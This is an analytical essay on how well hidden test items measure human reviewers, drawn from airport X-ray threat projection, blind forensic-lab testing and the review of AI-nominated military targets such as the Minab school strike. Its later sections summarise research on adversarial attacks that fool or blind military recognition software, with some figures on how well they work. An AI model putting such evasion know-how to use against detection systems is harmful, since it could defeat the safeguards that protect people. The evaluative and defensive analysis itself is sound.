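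Bhowmik and colleagues considered their artificial images hard to tell from real ones. But when tested on real images, software trained on the artificial ones reached a mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for finding the right objects in the right places) of 0.78, compared with 0.88 for software trained on real images. The gap was widest for knives, at 0.66 against 0.85. The cause may be a lack of variety rather than poor blending, since the artificial images contained only 123 different objects.

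Newer methods follow the physics more closely. *OneFocus* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds the φ values of bag and threat and accepts a position only if the whole threat fits inside the bag. *STING-BEE* (2025) describes a way to produce an image of a threat from any angle by scanning the object in three dimensions, rotating the scan in the computer, and calculating the resulting flat X-ray image. That could enlarge libraries like the one at Buser's airport, which held four views of each object. Both groups were making images to train software.

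### Inserting a threat into a three-dimensional scan

Many airports now use computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional scan that the screener can turn on the screen. Two overlapping objects no longer hide their true positions, so a bomb that passes through a shoe is plain to see. Wang, Megherbi and Breckon (2020), in *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, developed a method that works as follows:

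1. Isolate the threat. Staff scan it alone, on foam if necessary. The software discards the background and noise and keeps the largest connected object, including any hollow inside it. Points near the edge that could be either threat or noise get a lower weight, which softens the outline.
2. Map the bag. The software divides the scan into the space outside the bag, the empty space inside it, and the contents.
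3. Find a position. The software searches over three coordinates and three angles of rotation for the lowest cost (explained below).
4. Add streaks. Metal blocks so much of the beam that CT scans show dark and bright streaks around it. The software turns each slice of the scan back into the raw readings, corrupts those for rays that pass through metal in the bag or the threat, and rebuilds the slice.
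5. Combine the threat with the altered scan of the bag.
6. Score the result from 0 to 100, so that the system can reject poor images before a screener sees them.

The cost in step 3 is

cost = overlap + 0.01 × blocked points + height

The overlap is the total density of whatever already occupies the threat's position. It is zero in empty space and very high outside the bag. Points are blocked where the threat would meet something too dense to share its space. The height term stops a pistol from floating near the top of a half-empty suitcase. If the bag has no gap large enough, the software puts the threat where the contents are light, usually among clothes. To find the minimum, the software starts with many random positions and moves each one towards both the best position it has found and the best that any of them has found.

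Wang and colleagues examined 100 random results. They judged 92 good and two obviously unrealistic, and found the flaw in the other six only after more than two minutes of careful inspection. Screeners at Buser's airport saw an average of 345 insertions in half a year. If 2% of those were obviously unrealistic, a typical screener would have seen about seven.

Filtering by the automatic score would not reliably remove bad images. In a separate sample of 150 images, the good ones averaged 83 points out of 100 and the bad ones 46. But the bad ones' scores had a standard deviation of 48, so some obviously wrong images must have scored close to 100. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold strict enough to exclude bad images would also exclude good ones.

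They describe their images as indiscernible from real scans, but they judged this by inspecting the images themselves. A stronger test would ask screeners to tell the inserted threats from scans of bags that really contained one. The method also looks for a place where the threat fits, whereas an attacker would want a place where nobody would find it. It controls how the object looks and fits into the scene, but leaves largely to chance whether the situation is plausible.

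### Threats drawn by generative models

Image generators can draw a threat without a library of threat images. *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. The model takes a real X-ray image, a box drawn on the image and a word such as "knife", and repaints the inside of the box. The method keeps the real bag because bags generated by the model differed too much from real ones.

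The generated items were too clear compared with real threats, which usually lie under other things, so the researchers mixed part of another object in the bag into the threat. The items also often failed to fill the box, so another program had to find their real outline and redraw the box.

Adding the finished images to real ones raised a detector's mean average precision from 0.684 to 0.707, while images made with an older TIP method raised it to 0.690. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the images would deceive a screener. An explosives expert would also have to confirm that each generated image shows something that could work as a bomb, because the object only resembles the pictures the model learned from. When software inserts a scanned bomb, the correct answer is already known.

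### Simulated vehicles and sonar targets

Armed forces have few pictures of enemy equipment, so their researchers simulate it. Their studies show where simulated targets still differ from measured ones, but nearly all test recognition software, not human reviewers.

In *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues report several such experiments at the Dutch research organisation TNO. In one, they simulated sonar echoes from two dummy unexploded bombs, both aluminium cylinders, and injected them into sonar data recorded in the field. They trained software to distinguish the simulated bombs from real clutter on the seabed, then tested it on measurements of the real dummies.

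The result depended on how they displayed the data. In ordinary sonar images, which show where the echoes come from, the software recognised real dummies almost as well as simulated ones. In a display of how strongly the object echoes at each frequency and angle, it did much worse on the real ones. So a simulated target can be realistic in one display but not in another. A reviewer working with Maven may have many kinds of data to compare, so an inserted target that looks real in a photograph could look fake in another source.

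Heslinga and colleagues placed computer models of 15 types of military vehicle in photographed landscapes. Software trained only on these pictures reached a mean average precision of 0.34 on real photographs. Adding two real photographs of each type raised it to 0.56, and adding 24 raised it to 0.76. Even then, a plot of the software's internal data showed simulated pictures as separate from real ones. Software can thus learn from simulated pictures even when it represents them differently from real ones, so good training results don't show that a picture would pass as real.

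Infrared images pose other difficulties because they show heat. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, used a computer-game engine to imitate infrared pictures of vehicles from a US Army collection. They rendered whole scenes rather than inserting vehicles into real ones. The surface of their simulated SUV was too smooth and had reflections that the real one lacked. When they made the surface duller, and so more realistic, software confused the SUV with an armoured personnel carrier 24 times instead of 57. They used only night images, to avoid simulating sunlight.

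For another vehicle, an anti-aircraft gun, they did the opposite. Its hot engine panel looked like the personnel carrier's exhaust to the software, so they made the panel much darker than it really is, and recognition improved. The best picture for training software can therefore be deliberately unrealistic. If a military used such pictures to test human reviewers, the reviewers would see vehicles whose engines look cold.

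*Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024) compares drone photographs of tanks, mostly from the war in Ukraine, with pictures from a game engine and an image generator. The generator drew some tanks without a main gun, and the researchers kept some pictures with minor errors of this kind because flawless ones were hard to produce. They also found it hard to imitate the smoke, bad weather and poor quality common in real drone images, so a sharp artificial picture would stand out in a queue of grainy real ones.

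A vehicle inserted into a real drone image would need the same smoke and grain as the background, a shadow in the right direction, and perhaps tracks in the mud. Video is harder, because the object has to look right in every frame. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which inserting artificial objects into surveillance video did not improve detection of significant events. The reasons were unclear, and poor realism is only one possibility.

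Many test items for target review need no artificial object. For a decoy, a protected building or a misidentified truck, the military could use a real picture for which it has since established the correct answer. Evans and colleagues did this with old mammograms, which no radiologist reported recognising. In a real picture, the object already looks right and fits the scene. Test designers must still make the situation and the record believable, because an archived picture shows a particular place and season, and a reviewer may know that the bridge in the background has since collapsed.

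### The box, the label and the confidence score

When software chooses the targets, a reviewer judges the software's claim as well as the picture. Rogers and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for cargo, in which software draws a box around a suspicious object and adds a label and a confidence score before the operator looks. An inserted item needs the same additions. Without them, it would stand out from every other case in the queue, and it would test whether people can find an object unaided rather than whether they can reject a wrong suggestion. Monfort and colleagues found that false icons also made people miss other targets, so the box can change how someone searches the whole picture.

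A box, label and score written by hand could easily differ from the machine's own. The items that Sun and colleagues generated often fit loosely in the boxes requested for them. If test targets also fit loosely, a loose box could help reviewers recognize a test. Suppose that 3% of the queue is test items, and that 60% of test items but only 5% of real nominations have a loose box. Of 1,000 cases, 18 test items and about 49 real nominations would then have one. A reviewer who saw a loose box could put the chance of a test at 27% instead of 3% before looking at the target.

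If 5% of the test items had loose boxes, as real nominations do, loose boxes wouldn't help reviewers identify the tests. So a test item doesn't have to be flawless, and a perfect one might even look suspicious, but flaws should be about as common among test items as among real cases. A military can check this by comparing the boxes, scores, image quality and dates of its test items with those of ordinary nominations.

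A safer way to get the box, label and score is to run the finished picture through the machine and keep whatever it produces. If the machine doesn't nominate the object, the picture can't serve as a false nomination, because that error would never have reached the reviewer. Simulated objects may also get unusual scores if the software treats them as a different kind of picture, as it does with simulated vehicles in Heslinga and colleagues' plot.

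If high-confidence detections skip the analyst, as Lowrance and colleagues propose, the score also determines who sees the item. A test of analysts therefore needs pictures that the machine can't classify with high confidence, while a test of the final approver needs pictures that it misclassifies with high confidence. Changing the score by hand would send the item to the right person, but the score wouldn't match the picture.

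The rest of the record has to be consistent with the inserted target. In a test modelled on the Minab error, a good reviewer will ask for a newer picture, so whoever runs the test must have one ready that shows the school and its playground. Otherwise the request goes unanswered, and the reviewer either suspects a test or learns that asking is useless.

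## Do reviewers learn to recognise the test items?

Even a test item that looks entirely real can fail as a test if the reviewer has seen it before or heard about it from a colleague. Recognition here means identifying a case as a test by something other than the threat or error in it. A screener passes the test by stopping a bag because it contains a knife, but stopping it because the same knife came up last week teaches them nothing that helps against a real attacker.

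Reviewers can learn to recognise test items from visible flaws, repeated items, patterns in timing or paperwork, and other people. Recognition raises their scores without helping them catch more real threats. It may also lead them to look for signs of a test instead of errors.

### What recognition does to a score

Let s be the share of test items that a reviewer recognises, and h the share of the others that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer reports every item they recognise, then

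observed catch rate = s + (1 − s) × h

To find the true catch rate h from the observed one, turn the formula round:

h = (observed catch rate − s) / (1 − s)

For a reviewer with an observed catch rate of 90%, this gives:

| Share of tests recognised | True catch rate | Threats missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10 |
| 10% | 89% | 11 |
| 25% | 87% | 13 |
| 50% | 80% | 20 |
| 75% | 60% | 40 |

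So a little recognition barely changes the average score, but reviewers can still end up ranked in the wrong order. A veteran who recognises half of the test items and catches 80% of the rest scores 90%. A newcomer who recognises a tenth and catches 85% of the rest scores about 87%, even though the newcomer would catch more real threats.

The formula assumes that the recognised items are as hard as the others. If they are mostly easy ones, such as a gun on top of a small purse, the reviewer would have caught most of them anyway, and the true rate is higher than the formula gives.

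In cabin baggage screening, every inserted image contains a threat, so a screener who recognises a test also knows the right answer. Target review could avoid this by mixing valid test nominations with false ones. A reviewer who recognised a test would then know only that their answer would be scored. They might look harder than usual, which would still inflate the score, but they could not infer the right answer from recognising the test unless they remembered the particular item.

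### What guards at an Italian airport noticed

Bassetti (2017), in *Airport security contradictions*, describes in detail how screeners deal with TIP at work. She spent 13 months observing the checkpoint of a medium-sized international airport in northern Italy, recorded 35.5 hours of X-ray screening on video, and interviewed 24 guards.

Experienced guards recognised some test images from memory. They spotted others because the pixels at the object's edge differed slightly in brightness, which was visible only on some monitors. Sometimes they could tell because the object didn't suit the rest of the bag or the passenger who owned it.

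Guards could detect a test image without knowing what it showed. One had just caught a small box and, when Bassetti asked what it was, guessed that it might be for refilling a lighter. Another caught what she called "three balls" and had no idea whether they were bombs. A colleague recognised the picture immediately because he had missed it before, and neither seemed interested in what the object was. The TIP log records these detections as hits, but a guard who has learned to recognise the picture of the three balls may not notice the same explosive packed in another shape.

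Bassetti didn't count how many tests the guards recognised, and she studied one airport more than ten years ago. There is now a measurement for one kind of flaw. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) gave 83 screeners a simulated screening task using the 600 inserted images that other screeners had rated for realism. Each screener judged 600 images, a quarter of which contained a threat.

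Threats that lay at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find. According to the researchers' model, screeners would have missed these threats about 6.5 percentage points more often if they had been properly aligned. Threats that seemed to pass through another object were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to pick out the threat before noticing that its position is impossible.

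Only about one image in six had the alignment flaw, so removing the flaw would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. In the formula, the flaw is equivalent to screeners recognising about 9% of tests and catching the rest at their normal rate. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners mostly search for threats, not flaws.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about memory. The 83 screeners worked at the airport the images came from, so they may have seen some of the same bombs and pistols on duty. That would have helped them with both well-aligned and misaligned threats, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal it.

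### A small library comes round again

At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each screener received an average of 345 insertions per half-year, about half of them from each of two libraries of about 1,000 images. That is about 345 a year from each library. If the software picks images at random, a screener has seen about 29% of each library after one year.

A library holds only about 250 different objects. After a year the screener has seen about 75% of them from at least one angle, and three out of four insertions show an object they have seen before. Replacing a tenth of the images each year lowers these figures only slightly, because each image still stays in the library for about ten years on average.

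Reviewers don't necessarily remember an image they have seen before, and it is useful for a screener to learn what a common pistol looks like. In the hospital study by Evans and colleagues, no radiologist reported recognising a test case, and nobody saw the same mammogram twice in their ordinary work.

The airport in Bassetti's study had a library of 6,000 images, which the supplier replaced every six months. For a guard who saw 345 insertions in that time, the chance that an insertion showed an image they had already seen would rise to only about 6% by the end of the six months.

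But the checkpoint had more than 100 guards. At the same rate, they would together see about 34,500 insertions in six months, or nearly six per image. Bassetti reports that guards showed each test, caught or missed, to any nearby colleague who had a moment and discussed it, so they could learn the library's images faster than from their own tests alone.

### Four years of rising scores

Catch rates at Buser's airport rose to 90% or more over four years, which either skill or familiarity with the images could explain. If screeners' true catch rate had stayed at 85% throughout, recognising a third of the tests would have been enough to raise the observed rate to 90%.

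The two causes are hard to separate because every month at the X-ray machine gives a screener both more practice in reading bags and another look at the library, and the log records a hit either way. Comparing newcomers with veterans doesn't help, because newcomers lack both the practice and the memories. The workforce also changed, from 403 screeners in the first half-year to 497 in the last, so the average could have gone up because weaker screeners left and better ones joined.

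If screeners detect fewer threats in new images, that doesn't prove they remembered the old ones, because airports don't normally replace images at random. If an airport swaps its easiest images for harder ones, as Buser and colleagues advise, screeners will do worse on the new images even if they remember none of the old ones.

If screeners had become better at reading X-ray images, they should also have found more of the auditors' items in covert tests. The study included 1,184 of these tests, or about 150 per half-year. With so few, chance alone would typically move the difference between the first and last half-years by about 5 percentage points, enough to hide a real improvement of a few points.

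### Timing and paperwork

Even where no noise or delay gives a test away, the schedule can help a reviewer guess when one is coming. If the software inserted a threat into every fiftieth bag, a screener who had just had a test could relax for the next 49. If every bag has the same chance of containing a test, whatever came before it, the last test doesn't help the screener predict the next one. A rule against inserting two threats within ten bags would again let screeners relax briefly after each test.

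Crime laboratories must take regular proficiency tests to keep their accreditation. They often buy the tests from an outside vendor, and the analysts know they are being tested. According to Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2021), in *The Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, such tests often differ from real cases in their paperwork, packaging and type of evidence.

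In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, began mixing disguised tests into its analysts' normal work. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes the tests given to firearms examiners, who compare the microscopic marks on bullets and cartridge cases. According to the center's press release (2016), by November 2016 analysts in five sections no longer knew whether they were working on a real case or a test.

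The laboratory's quality division, which is separate from the testing sections, prepares evidence to look like an ordinary case and submits it through the usual channels. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article on the programme, an indispensable feature of the laboratory is that case managers stand between the people who request tests and the analysts who carry them out. Presumably this helps because an analyst who doesn't deal with the requester can't notice that no detective is waiting for the result.

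Between September 2015 and December 2018, the quality division submitted 973 disguised cases. The laboratory completed 901 of them, and analysts recognised 51 of those (5.7%) as tests. That share would hardly distort a score. If analysts caught the error in every test they recognised, an observed catch rate of 90% would mean a rate of 89.4% on the tests they didn't recognise.

The real share may be higher, because analysts who recognise a test but don't say so aren't counted. The results also can't show whether recognition helped anyone. Hundl and colleagues report that analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, so those who recognised a test could not have done better than those who didn't.

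Many of the Houston cases were also fairly easy to disguise, because one tube of blood looks much like another and the disguise depends mainly on the label and the forms. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 317 of the cases up to July 2018 were blood samples, of which 89 contained no alcohol and 228 had one of five target concentrations. The repeated concentrations could still have helped analysts recognise the test samples, since real drivers can have any concentration, but nothing suggests that analysts noticed the pattern.

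A military target comes with far more detail that could reveal a test. A reviewer can look up the place on a map, check an older picture or ask another unit what it has seen there. If someone has pasted a missile launcher into a photograph, the other sources will show no trace of it. Careful reviewers would then recognise more tests than careless ones because they check more. Their scores would reflect this good habit, but would no longer measure how often they catch errors that fit all the available records.

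Reviewers may learn to recognise test items, which is another reason to prefer real places with real records. In a test modelled on the Minab school, the old database entry, the old picture and the newer picture that contradicts them are all genuine. A reviewer who investigates finds the error the same way they would in a real case.

### When reviewers pool what they know

At Bassetti's airport, a guard who spotted a test on a colleague's monitor could quickly tip the colleague off. The security company then began ranking guards by their monthly scores and giving the top three a fuel voucher worth €50 each, but the guards kept helping one another.

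Online crowd work is an extreme case of the same problem. Companies pay people small sums for tasks such as labelling pictures, and mix in questions with known answers to find careless workers. Checco, Bates and Demartini have shown that colluding workers can learn to detect these questions.

This can work even if the check questions look exactly like the others. In an invented example, a company sends each ordinary question to three of its several hundred workers. Each worker answers 100 questions, ten of which are checks from a stock of 50. If 20 workers compare their lists, each check question appears on four lists on average, while very few ordinary questions appear on even two. Any question on four or more lists must be a check, because no ordinary question goes to more than three workers.

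Target reviewers could make the same discovery by accident. If two analysts at the same stage find that they have both assessed the same truck at the same crossroads, one of them may well wonder why. If 20 analysts each see 100 test items a year from a library of 200, each item will come up ten times on average across the team. To avoid all repeats, the military would need 2,000 new items a year. The Houston laboratory, by comparison, submitted about 24 disguised cases a month across all its sections.

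### Looking for the test instead of the threat

Bassetti saw a change in the tests alter how guards worked. In September 2013, the airport's equipment supplier delivered a new library of test images. The old library had mostly shown dangerous objects such as guns and bomb parts. The new one also included objects that are common in real bags, such as nail files, large bottles of liquid and even small bottles that passengers may carry if they put them through the machine separately.

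At about the same time, the security company began to impose unpaid extra hours or a pay cut on guards who caught less than 80% of tests in a month. Different companies made the two decisions without coordinating.

Guards responded by pressing the TIP button for nearly every bag or tray, apart from those with only shoes or a laptop. One told Bassetti that she might see a packet of sweets, think it could be a test, and press the button, but "then you forget the knife!" The guards knew that pressing by default wasn't good practice, but they thought it was better than having to decide each time whether a bottle was real. Each press also stopped the belt and made the queue longer.

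A guard who presses for nearly every bag will catch nearly every test image, so the score no longer measures how well the guard detects threats. Pressing often on bags without a test image used to be seen as a sign of inexperience, but colleagues and even the local manager came to accept it. The company dropped the penalties after union meetings and a complaint to the labour inspectorate, but the habit remained. Scores still counted in the exam that guards had to pass every three years.

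The on-screen messages can create a different problem. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who meet threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is harmless once they see a message that it contains no inserted image, even though it could still contain a real threat.

In target review, a similar mistake could leave a dangerous record in place. A reviewer might take a real nomination of a school for a test and reject it. The school is safe for the moment, but the reviewer may see no need to report the wrong entry, and the software could nominate the school again next week. Telling the reviewer immediately that the case was real would help, provided the reviewer then has to record what was wrong with the nomination.

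### How to measure recognition

The best way to separate skill from familiarity is to control who sees which items. An airport could divide its library at random into halves A and B. For six months, half of the screeners would see only A and the rest only B, and then everyone would see both. Any general improvement in reading X-ray images would help a screener equally with both halves, so a higher catch rate on the familiar half would come from having seen those items before.

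If screeners caught 90% of familiar items and 82% of new ones, the share recognised under the formula would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 44%. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 290 showings each of familiar and new items, which ten screeners at Buser's airport would see in a month. The two halves would need to contain different objects, not just different images of the same objects. Screeners would also have to avoid telling each other what they saw, because tips would make the new items easier to catch and the estimate too low.

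Response times can also help show whether reviewers recognise test items. A screener who remembers an item should respond sooner, but screeners also respond quickly to easy threats, so the fair comparison is between the first and later showings of the same item. Reviewers who suspect a test could also respond more slowly, if they look harder before they answer.

Another method is to ask reviewers which cases they think are tests, after they have decided and before any message appears, and to pay them for correct guesses. If a correct guess earns €10 and a wrong one costs €1, a reviewer gains on average by guessing whenever the chance of a test is above 9%, so reviewers will report even a vague hunch. If the reward and the penalty are equal, they gain by guessing only when a test seems more likely than not.

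Some guesses will be right by luck. If reviewers labelled 30% of the test items as tests, but also 10% of the ordinary cases, they would have recognised about (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 22%, of the test items. Paying people to hunt for tests encourages the habit that the method is supposed to detect, so the paid guessing belongs in a short trial away from live work, with old test items mixed into old real cases.

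Covert tests provide an outside check on whether screeners are learning to recognise the library of test images. The auditors' items are harder to find anyway, so a single comparison of the catch rates on covert tests and library images proves little. A gap that widens year after year would suggest that screeners are learning the library. A military could run a similar check with a small set of false nominations from a separate team, each used only once. If reviewers did much worse on these than on the regular test items, and independent experts judged the two sets equally hard, the likely reason would be that reviewers recognised the regular items.

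## Does a good score show that reviewers would catch deliberate deception?

Accidental errors, such as an outdated record or a misidentified truck, tend to recur in the same forms. An enemy who wants to mislead a reviewer drops the tricks that fail and looks for others. A catch rate on test items therefore applies to deliberate deception only if the reviewer has some information that reveals the deception and the test items resemble the tricks the enemy will use.

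The table sorts deceptions by what the reviewer sees. The last column is conjecture.

| Deception | What the software does | What the reviewer sees | What could give it away | Possible test item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy that fools software and people | Nominates it | A convincing target | Another sensor or an earlier picture | A real picture of a decoy, with what other sensors recorded |
| Change that makes the software see a false target | Nominates a harmless object | A harmless object, perhaps oddly painted, with a wrong label | The picture itself | A picture that the software really mislabels |
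| Change that hides a real target from the software | Nominates nothing | Nothing | A search without the software's help | A vehicle the software missed, in pictures that analysts search unaided |
| False or stale data | Nominates the wrong place | A picture that fits the record | A newer picture or an independent record | A genuine outdated record, with a newer picture in reserve |

### Decoys that fool software and people

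In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, and that Russian drone crews mistook them for real ones. Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in advertising the success, said the copies had drawn at least ten cruise missiles. The report was about people watching drone video, not recognition software, but a target reviewer would face the same situation, judging a picture of an object built to look real from the air.

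Deception still has to fool a person even where software guides the weapon. According to Air Force Times, every Ukrainian drone company that spoke with its sister publication Military Times said it leaves the final strike decision to a human operator.

If nobody could tell the decoy from a real launcher in the picture supplied, the catch rate would measure only the reviewer's caution. A reviewer who rejects 20% of all launchers would catch 20% of the decoys, and one who rejects 60% would catch 60%, but both would have a sensitivity (d′) of zero. Such an item is useful only if the reviewer can ask for more evidence, and the test should then record whether they asked.

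Other sensors can often provide more evidence. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the RAND research institute, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that a printed pattern meant to fool a camera would not fool a radar or a system that intercepts radio signals. Similarly, a wooden decoy launcher should not fool sensors that detect radio signals or engine heat, though a careful enemy could add a transmitter and a heater. Zhang and colleagues also warn that an enemy who can track a radar very accurately could use transmitters to put false information anywhere in its image, fooling both software and people.

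Decoys can also overwhelm reviewers by their number. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the enemy knows that people check every detection and can use decoys to produce more false detections than reviewers have time to check. The study examined only attempts to hide objects and left decoys to future work. Test items that make up 3% of a queue wouldn't show how a reviewer copes when half the queue is decoys.

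### Changes that mislead only the software

Recognition software can make mistakes that no person would make. Zhang and colleagues mention a 3D-printed turtle whose pattern led software to classify it as a rifle. This is an adversarial attack, in which the attacker works out which changes to a picture or object will push the software towards a wrong answer.

When the attack creates a false target, the reviewer can catch the error because the picture still shows a turtle. A planted false nomination tests whether they look at the picture or accept the label. The display matters as much as the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues altered a recording of the words "we plan on retreating" so that software transcribed it as "continue forward", though it sounded much the same to people. A reviewer would need the recording, not just the transcript, to catch the mistake. The attack required complete knowledge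 of the software, and it failed when the researchers sent the recording over a radio.

If an attack hides a target from the software, the target never reaches the review queue. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf tested such an attack at the Dutch research organisation TNO and describe it in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They computed one faint pattern and laid it over whole video frames of military and civilian vehicles, changing no pixel by more than about 3% of the full brightness range. They developed the pattern on two types of vehicle and tested it on seven others in daytime infrared video. The software's mean average precision, the 0-to-1 score used earlier, fell from 0.62 to 0.02. In a similar experiment, random noise of the same strength made almost no difference.

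The attack requires a full copy of the software and access to the camera or its output. A pattern made for one kind of video also worked much less well on the others, lowering the score by 2% to 42%. Van Lier and colleagues think trained operators might notice the pattern even though untrained people don't, but they tested no one. Only the unaided searches that Lowrance and colleagues propose could measure operators' ability to notice it.

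Attacks on real objects are harder. Zhang and colleagues attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. In a digital trial, patches had cut detection to almost nothing. On the real Jeep, they stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work from the distances at which surveillance aircraft fly. A person would almost certainly notice a patch that large, so a reviewer may be better placed than the software to catch this trick.

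Some tricks also stop working soon after the other side discovers them. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues added small metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots, to radar images of vehicles. The software's mean average precision fell from 0.57 to 0.32, but recovered to 0.56 after retraining on images with reflectors. A test item based on the reflectors would then be out of date, because the retrained software would rarely make the mistake the reviewer is supposed to catch. Test items therefore need to be rechecked after each software update to see which still produce an error.

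### False or stale data behind an ordinary picture

The strike on the school in Minab is the best-documented case in which the picture matched the record and both were wrong. As far as anyone has reported, no enemy planted the error. But a reviewer given a planted record would be in much the same position as the people who reviewed the school, so the information those people had is relevant.

CNN reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises the report, which relied on three unnamed sources, two of whom said the commanders went ahead for the sake of speed. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. Both it and the story of the analyst's lost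 remark could be true, since the warning was about the age of the record and the remark was about what stood there.

The warning may have been easy to dismiss because it was common. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, since analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. A flag that appears on a large share of the records does little to show which of them are wrong. Officials quoted in Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* said the pace had also cut the time available for checks.

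Centcom may also have skipped a safeguard called target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine in which officials check the accuracy of the intelligence and any new pictures. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but whether it started vetting them remains unclear, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. One former intelligence official called skipping this step on the first day of a campaign "unthinkable".

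Checking one record against another might not have helped. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Pentagon's 1980s database is still the national source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. If that database lists a school as a naval building, the no-strike list probably omits the school too. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public maps, which would give reviewers a source outside the military's records.

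An enemy who could alter a database entry would presumably alter its date too, so no warning would appear. The comparison suggested earlier for Maven's new flags would cover both situations, because it would show the same outdated records with and without a warning. The test would have to include the commanders. If CNN's sources are right, even an analyst with a perfect score could not have saved the school, because people above the analysts decided to go ahead.

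### What a library leaves out

A library of test items contains deceptions that somebody already knows. Let c be the share of the enemy's deceptions that resemble something in the library, h₁ the reviewer's catch rate on those, and h₂ the catch rate on the rest. Then

true catch rate = c × h₁ + (1 − c) × h₂

Suppose the library covers 60% of the deceptions that a reviewer meets, and the reviewer catches 90% of those and 30% of the others. The true catch rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The test score is 90%, so a commander expects 10 deceptions in 100 to get through, but 34 do.

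| Share covered by the library | Score on test items | True catch rate | Missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 10 |
| 80% | 90% | 78% | 22 |
| 60% | 90% | 66% | 34 |
| 40% | 90% | 54% | 46 |
| 20% | 90% | 42% | 58 |

The score stays at 90% in every row, so it would not reveal a fall in coverage. An enemy benefits from reducing coverage, because in the 60% case its familiar tricks succeed one time in ten and its new ones seven times in ten. An enemy who can tell which missiles hit decoys will switch to the new tricks, and the true rate will drift towards 30%.

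More practice on the library can't close the gap. In the 60% case, 28 of the 34 deceptions that get through are of a kind the library lacks, so a reviewer who learned to catch every familiar deception would still catch only 72% overall.

Nobody knows c, the share of the enemy's deceptions that resemble library items. Estimating it from the deceptions that reviewers have caught would give too high a figure, because reviewers catch familiar deceptions more often. In the example, 54 of every 66 catches are familiar, so the library would seem to cover 82% of the enemy's deceptions when it covers 60%. Correcting the figure would require data on the missed deceptions, which the military hasn't found. Inspecting targets after a strike would help where troops can reach the place, or where a later picture shows splintered wood instead of a burnt-out launcher.

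### A program that was confident and wrong

Coverage can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* recounts a test that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. An experimental target-recognition program had worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at a slanting angle. When it was given data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence was 90%.

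Simpson blamed the training data. The figures are only approximate, because they come from a few remarks by one official, with no published report or count of the pictures. They still show why confidence scores can't be trusted to reveal when a situation is unfamiliar. In the process Lowrance and colleagues propose, errors like these could go straight to the final approver.

A reviewer who catches 80% of false nominations and passes every sound one can be adequate when 90% of nominations are sound but dangerous when only 25% are.

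| Out of 100 nominations | Familiar conditions | New sensor and angle |
|---|---|---|
| False nominations | 10 | 75 |
| False nominations approved | 2 | 15 |
| Sound nominations approved | 90 | 25 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 2% | 38% |

The catch rate is 80% in both columns, and a test built from the first sensor's pictures would have given the same figure. The real result would probably be worse than 38%, because the reviewer would also be viewing pictures from an unfamiliar angle, each with a confident label. In the army experiment by Monfort and colleagues, people accepted false icons more readily when there were more of them.

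Some officers expect human judgement to make up for this. Cropsey, an Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, says that restricting AI to narrow uses lets operators second-guess it, since they have a good idea of what the results should look like. That is reasonable while conditions stay familiar, but an enemy can choose a new season, place or kind of vehicle, and then both the operator's intuition and the software may be unreliable.

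A partial remedy is to sort the test items by sensor, angle, season and type of target, and to report a separate score for each category. The commander could then see from any blanks in the table where reviewers' performance is unknown, whereas an average over all the items would hide those gaps.

### Weak reviewers, bad displays and physical decoys

Test items are still worth using because a low score is informative. A reviewer who misses half of the known decoys is unlikely to do well on unknown ones. If a display hides the date of a picture, everybody will score lower on outdated records, and the military can fix the display without knowing what the enemy will try next. But a high score isn't evidence that reviewers would catch tricks the library lacks.

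Trials with physical decoys could supply some of that evidence, much as covert tests do at airports. A separate team would place real objects in the open, such as inflatable launchers, painted trucks, or real vehicles carrying patches. Ordinary aircraft or satellites would record the scene, the usual software would process the recordings, and reviewers would get whatever the software nominated, without being told about the test. The objects would also have to be inserted safely, which is a separate problem.

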